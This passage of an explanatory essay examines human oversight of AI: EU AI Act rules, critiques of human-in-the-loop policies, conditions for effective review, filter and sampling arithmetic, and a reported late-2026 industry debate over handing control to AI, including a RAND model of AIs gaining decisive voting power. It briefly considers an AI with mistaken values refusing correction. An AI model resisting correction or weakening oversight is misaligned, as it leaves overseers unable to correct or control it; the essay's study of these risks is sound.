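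Mitchell and colleagues worry that companies will train their systems on approvals from people whose judgement has already worsened, which would make the systems even better at getting approval. They don't show that this has happened. Sharma and colleagues' ratings make the risk more plausible, though only a minority of users rate conversations, and those who do may not be typical.

The value judgements category is the closest anyone has come to measuring value corruption in ordinary use, but what it measures isn't quite corruption. A woman who accepts Claude's verdict on her partner might agree with it after careful reflection, and the verdict might be right. The study also has no comparison with life without AI. Friends, relatives and online forums also give confident verdicts on other people's partners, and nobody has counted how often.

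## What the evidence implies for human oversight of AI

European law will require a person to oversee AI systems that companies or governments use to help decide whether someone gets a job, a loan or a benefit payment. But when a user asks Claude for a verdict on her partner, nobody checks the answer or is legally required to.

### What the rules require

The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt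 police and border authorities from this last rule.

The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the delay gives businesses time to prepare, as many of the technical standards are unfinished. The amendment also weakened the duty to train staff who work with AI. Companies previously had to ensure that these staff understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures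 to support that understanding.

Governments have made looser promises about weapons. A US Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use them.

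The 2022 promise is broader because it also covers the people who inform the decision, as Petrov did. A government could keep a promise about the final decision alone while software did Petrov's job and a president had a few minutes to act on the software's conclusion.

### Critics and defenders of the human in the loop

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of such algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He also thought the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An official can answer criticism of an unreliable risk score by saying that a person makes the final decision, even though this doesn't make the score more reliable. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit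 both to public review before going ahead.

The AI Act partly avoids this problem because it also sets requirements for accuracy and data, and treats oversight mainly as protection against the risks that remain. But Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests that range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The choice of test could determine who passes. For example, Anthropic's arrangement would do well on a checklist because its testers could refuse any command, but they approved most of the dangerous ones.

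The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure over which she had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The Tempe crash fits this description fairly well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, whereas the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, so some of the blame was fair, but Uber had halved the number of operators in each car and switched off the factory-fitted emergency brake. Elish also used Flight 447 as an example, and courts have since convicted the companies in that case, though it took almost 17 years.

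Three law professors, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argued in 2023 that lawmakers often put a person in the loop without deciding what that person is supposed to do. They listed nine roles, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, treating the people affected with dignity, slowing a process down, and being the person who can be held liable. These roles call for different people and different working conditions. Someone who must take over in an emergency needs constant practice, while someone who explains decisions to disappointed applicants needs patience and a good knowledge of the rules. If the law requires only "oversight", the employer may hire someone who isn't equipped for either role.

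Defenders of human oversight can reply that accuracy isn't its only purpose. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) also mentions accountability and preserving human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. A court can question an official about her reasons, and voters can remove the politicians she works for. A person whom a bank turns down can put her case to someone who can change the decision, and EU data protection law already gives people a right to this for many fully automated decisions.

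People may also recognize errors that a machine would not. Suppose a rule stops someone's benefits after a missed appointment, and a system correctly applies it to a woman who was giving birth at the time. Anyone who understands the rule's purpose can see that the result is absurd, but a current language model probably would too, so the argument now has to rest on subtler cases. In the experiments with distorted images, people and models tended to make different mistakes, which is some evidence that a person may catch some errors that a second model would miss.

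All these arguments assume that the person can change the outcome. An applicant gains nothing by appealing to an official who always upholds the machine's decision, and Elish objected to punishing people in that official's position for the machine's mistakes.

### Conditions for effective oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the next, the person also detects the AI's errors and decides whether to override them. At the highest, the person and the AI achieve synergy, meaning they do better together than either would alone. The experiments on combining people with AI suggest synergy is uncommon, so a law that relied on it would usually not work as intended.

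Five of the table's six conditions are based on the four that Sterz and colleagues list. Their condition of sufficient knowledge of the situation appears in the table as two, information and competence. The sixth condition is time, which Gaube and colleagues count among the organizational factors. The last column covers Article 14 and the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

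| Condition | A failure where it was missing | Does the AI Act require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Approval requests showed a command without showing what it would do | Yes |
| Power to intervene | Junior Robodebt staff could object but couldn't stop the scheme | Yes |
| Competence | Boeing 747 pilots struggled when a familiar emergency took an unfamiliar form | Yes |
| Attention | Testers approved more dangerous commands as a session went on | Only awareness of automation bias |
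| Motive | Senior Robodebt officials would have had to find the expected savings elsewhere | No |
| Time | Uber's test car sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before impact | Not by name, though "support" might include it |

Oversight can fail if any one of these six conditions isn't met. If each were met 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would be met at once only 53% of the time.

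The Act is strongest on what an employer can write into a manual or job description, and weakest on attention and motive. Knowing about automation bias is a poor substitute for paying attention. The doctors in Pakistan had trained in AI, but flawed advice still lowered their scores.

Overseers' motivation depends partly on whether the work is bearable. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for wrongly awarded points once they understood the AI's weaknesses, or about making sure that borderline cases were fair. They also wanted to know exactly what their responsibilities were and to compare notes with other overseers. The workshops studied people's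 preferences, so they don't show which approach finds the most errors.

Even a capable and motivated overseer may miss problems that can only be seen or fixed at another level. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a developer watches for a decline in the system's accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order the developer to retrain the system. The first layer isn't enough on its own. In Robodebt, tribunals corrected individual debts without stopping the scheme.

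### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues argue that long hours of overseeing AI wear down the abilities an overseer needs. They propose measures meant to slow this decline or compensate for it.

Deliberate friction makes the user think before she approves an agent's recommendation. She might have to record her own decision before seeing the recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. The software could also offer her several options instead of one to accept or reject. Buçinca's experiments support the idea, although people disliked having to think first. Friction also takes time. Forming her own view for five minutes before each of 100 approvals would take an overseer more than eight hours.

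Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks and *rotation*, in which people move between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Both should help with tiredness, but neither can fix a check that is weak even when people are alert. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so replacing tired testers with fresh ones would at best have kept the rate near that level.

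Overseers would regularly do the underlying work without AI to preserve their skill. But in the colonoscopy study, the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate dropped even though they still did many examinations without AI. If the AI caused the drop, some regular practice is not enough. The kind of practice probably matters too, since the Dutch pilots who had trained on varied failures coped far better with a new failure than those who had repeated the same runs.

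Another proposal is for employers to measure how well oversight is working by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. Airports do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into luggage scans. An overseer who misses too many takes a break or retrains. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should help her notice them, but her score may then overstate how well she would do without the planted ones. Measuring her accurately also takes many planted errors. If she catches 40 out of 50, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

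Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. A reviewer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors will also learn to look for them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating roles so that nobody approves output they benefit from, but a programmer working alone with an agent can't do this.

The paper considers the objection that people will simply adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while a plan is already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. The paper offers an argument and a list of measures, some of them new, but nobody has yet tested the whole set on people who supervise agents.

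### Reviewing 20 decisions out of 2,000

A person can slow down to check only a small share of an agent's decisions, so someone or something has to choose which ones the person sees. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and ten are wrong. A reviewer has time to check 20, and she recognizes 80% of the errors she sees.

If she picks her 20 at random, she sees 1% of the errors and catches 0.8%, or about one error every 12 or 13 working days. If a filter sends her 90% of the errors, she catches 72%. To do as well without a filter, she would have to review 1,800 decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves 16 seconds for each.

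| What the reviewer looks at | Errors she sees, out of 10 | Errors she catches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 decisions at random | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 20 decisions from a filter that flags 90% of errors and hardly any correct decisions | 9 | 72% |
| 20 of those flagged by a filter that also flags 5% of correct decisions | 1.7 | 13% |
| 1,800 decisions at random | 9 | 72% |

The 72% figure also depends on the filter raising few false alarms. Her pile of 20 has room for only 11 correct decisions alongside the nine errors, so the filter must wrongly flag no more than 11 of the 1,990 correct decisions. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, it flags about 109 decisions in total, of which she reviews only 20, and she catches 13% of the errors. An organization should therefore check a filter's false alarm rate even if the filter detects 90% of errors.

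A good filter also gives her a reason to look closely, because almost half the decisions she sees are wrong. With a random sample, she would see an error only about once every ten days and would probably get worse at spotting errors.

But her safety record now depends on the filter. Suppose an update causes the agent to make two errors a day of a new kind that the filter never flags. She could reserve five of her 20 places for random checks, but it would still take her about 250 working days on average to catch the first new error, by which time the agent would have made about 500. Planting errors would test the filter much faster, but only for the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant.

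She could instead select decisions by what is at stake. If 0.8% of the 2,000 decisions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's estimate for its own models, she could review all 16 of them and four others. A plain rule, such as "hold every deletion and every payment above $1,000", is also easier for people to inspect than a filter learned by another model. The rule would still miss an irreversible action hidden in something that looks routine, such as a setup script.

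### Remedies that don't rely on one overseer

The simplest way to make oversight depend less on one person's judgement is to spread the power to decide. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, both will miss only 4%. But a second reviewer who can see that the first has approved is no longer independent, which is presumably why Article 14 requires separate verification of a face match. In larger groups, the people who refused in Milgram's laboratory and at Józefów seem to have made it easier for others to refuse. The same reasoning supports having several AI developers instead of one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) lists preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of competition. But competition also gives every company a reason to remove the people who slow it down, so spreading power among companies can weaken oversight inside each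 one.

Some irreversible choices can be delayed at little expense. If Grigorev's cloud provider had waited a day before deleting his database, he would have lost only some storage fees. Delay is useful when new information can arrive in the meantime, as with the submarine B-59. It is harmful when a rival can act first, and it does little for an organization that already has the relevant facts and ignores them.

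AI could also help people deliberate. In a 2024 study, Michael Henry Tessler and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had small groups in Britain discuss divisive political questions. A language model read each person's opinion and drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest advantage, and their views moved closer together. But agreement doesn't prove that a decision is good. A mediator chooses what to emphasize, and different wording can change people's answers when strong considerations conflict. Such a tool would be safer if the group could choose between mediators from different suppliers and see the original opinions.

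Finally, an AI could have values of its own and refuse to take part in wrongdoing, as many of the human agents did in the tax game. This would replace some of the resistance that disappears when machines take over people's jobs. It is also the remedy that conflicts most with human oversight, because an AI with mistaken values might refuse correction just as firmly. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic tries to separate the two kinds of refusal. The model may decline to help, like a conscientious objector, but may not deceive its overseers or sabotage their attempts to correct it. The distinction is sensible, although it limits how much such an AI can help people when its overseers are the ones doing wrong.

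Dispersal and delay have an advantage over the other two remedies in unfamiliar conditions because they don't require anyone to specify the right values beforehand. They only make it more likely that someone will notice a mistake in time to undo it.

### The November 2026 dispute over ceding decisions to AI

Oversight rules assume that people should keep the final say. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether they all believed this.

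Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture at Harvard in October that the industry largely expects AI to take increasing control of companies and governments, because people think this is inevitable and not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). His essay *The Silent Consensus* (OpenAI), which gives his own views and not the company's, describes a process much like gradual disempowerment, in which owners stop taking part in their firms because human involvement only slows the firms down, and markets may come to serve machines as much as people.

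In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control leads to avoidable deaths and becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare it with self-driving cars, which they think should replace most human driving once statistics show that they are safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told *The New York Times* in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many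 other cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Critics see this as a slippery slope. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in November that if curing cancer means losing all agency, control and voice in the future, that is "a terrible sales pitch", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports.

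In a reply printed in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He compares government by AI to autocracy. Supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks AI can help citizens find common ground while people keep making the political decisions.

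Amodei treats automating a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as a separate question. He thinks it will save many lives, but that society may want to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, and may also want to limit how freely AI builds its own successors. He accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) writes that Axios stood by its report, and adds that the two sides may be closer in practice than their language suggests.

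Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, they reasoned that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they can't understand it. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than have humanity give up control over its future.

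Both companies publicly reject government by AI, but they disagree in practice about where delegation should stop. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear at the extremes, but many decisions involve both. Calculating a welfare debt was a narrow task, and it was also how the Australian government exercised power over hundreds of thousands of people. The comparison with cars has a similar limit. Everyone agrees that a car should reach its destination without hitting anyone, so statistics can show which driver is better. But people often disagree about what a society should aim for, and a safety record can't settle that disagreement.

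A long series of reasonable delegations could also add up to a handover that nobody chose. *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), from the American policy institute RAND, tries to track this with the mathematics of group decisions. The researchers added AIs to decision-making groups and looked at which coalitions could then decide an outcome. Take a committee of five people in which any three can pass a motion. If four AIs join with full votes, a majority is five, so the people can pass a motion without any AI only if they are unanimous, while the AIs need just one human ally. When a fifth AI joins, a majority is six, and the people can no longer pass anything alone. In the researchers' most extreme outcome, people can't recover their power unless the AIs choose to return it, and by then people may lack the skills to use it.

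The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that no AI company has a workable way to avoid a handover of control to AI. He thinks Amodei has consistently called for democratic control but wonders what that would mean in practice. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, has proposed using AI to monitor other AI and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Thezvi objects that this requires a cap on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Thezvi considers every alternative to a handover worse, except not building superintelligent AI. That may be too pessimistic about partial measures, since limits on irreversible decisions would help even if they only delayed a handover. But he is right that a promise to keep people in control needs a mechanism. In September, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. Amodei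 says it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but he has not said how much supervision would count as meaningful.
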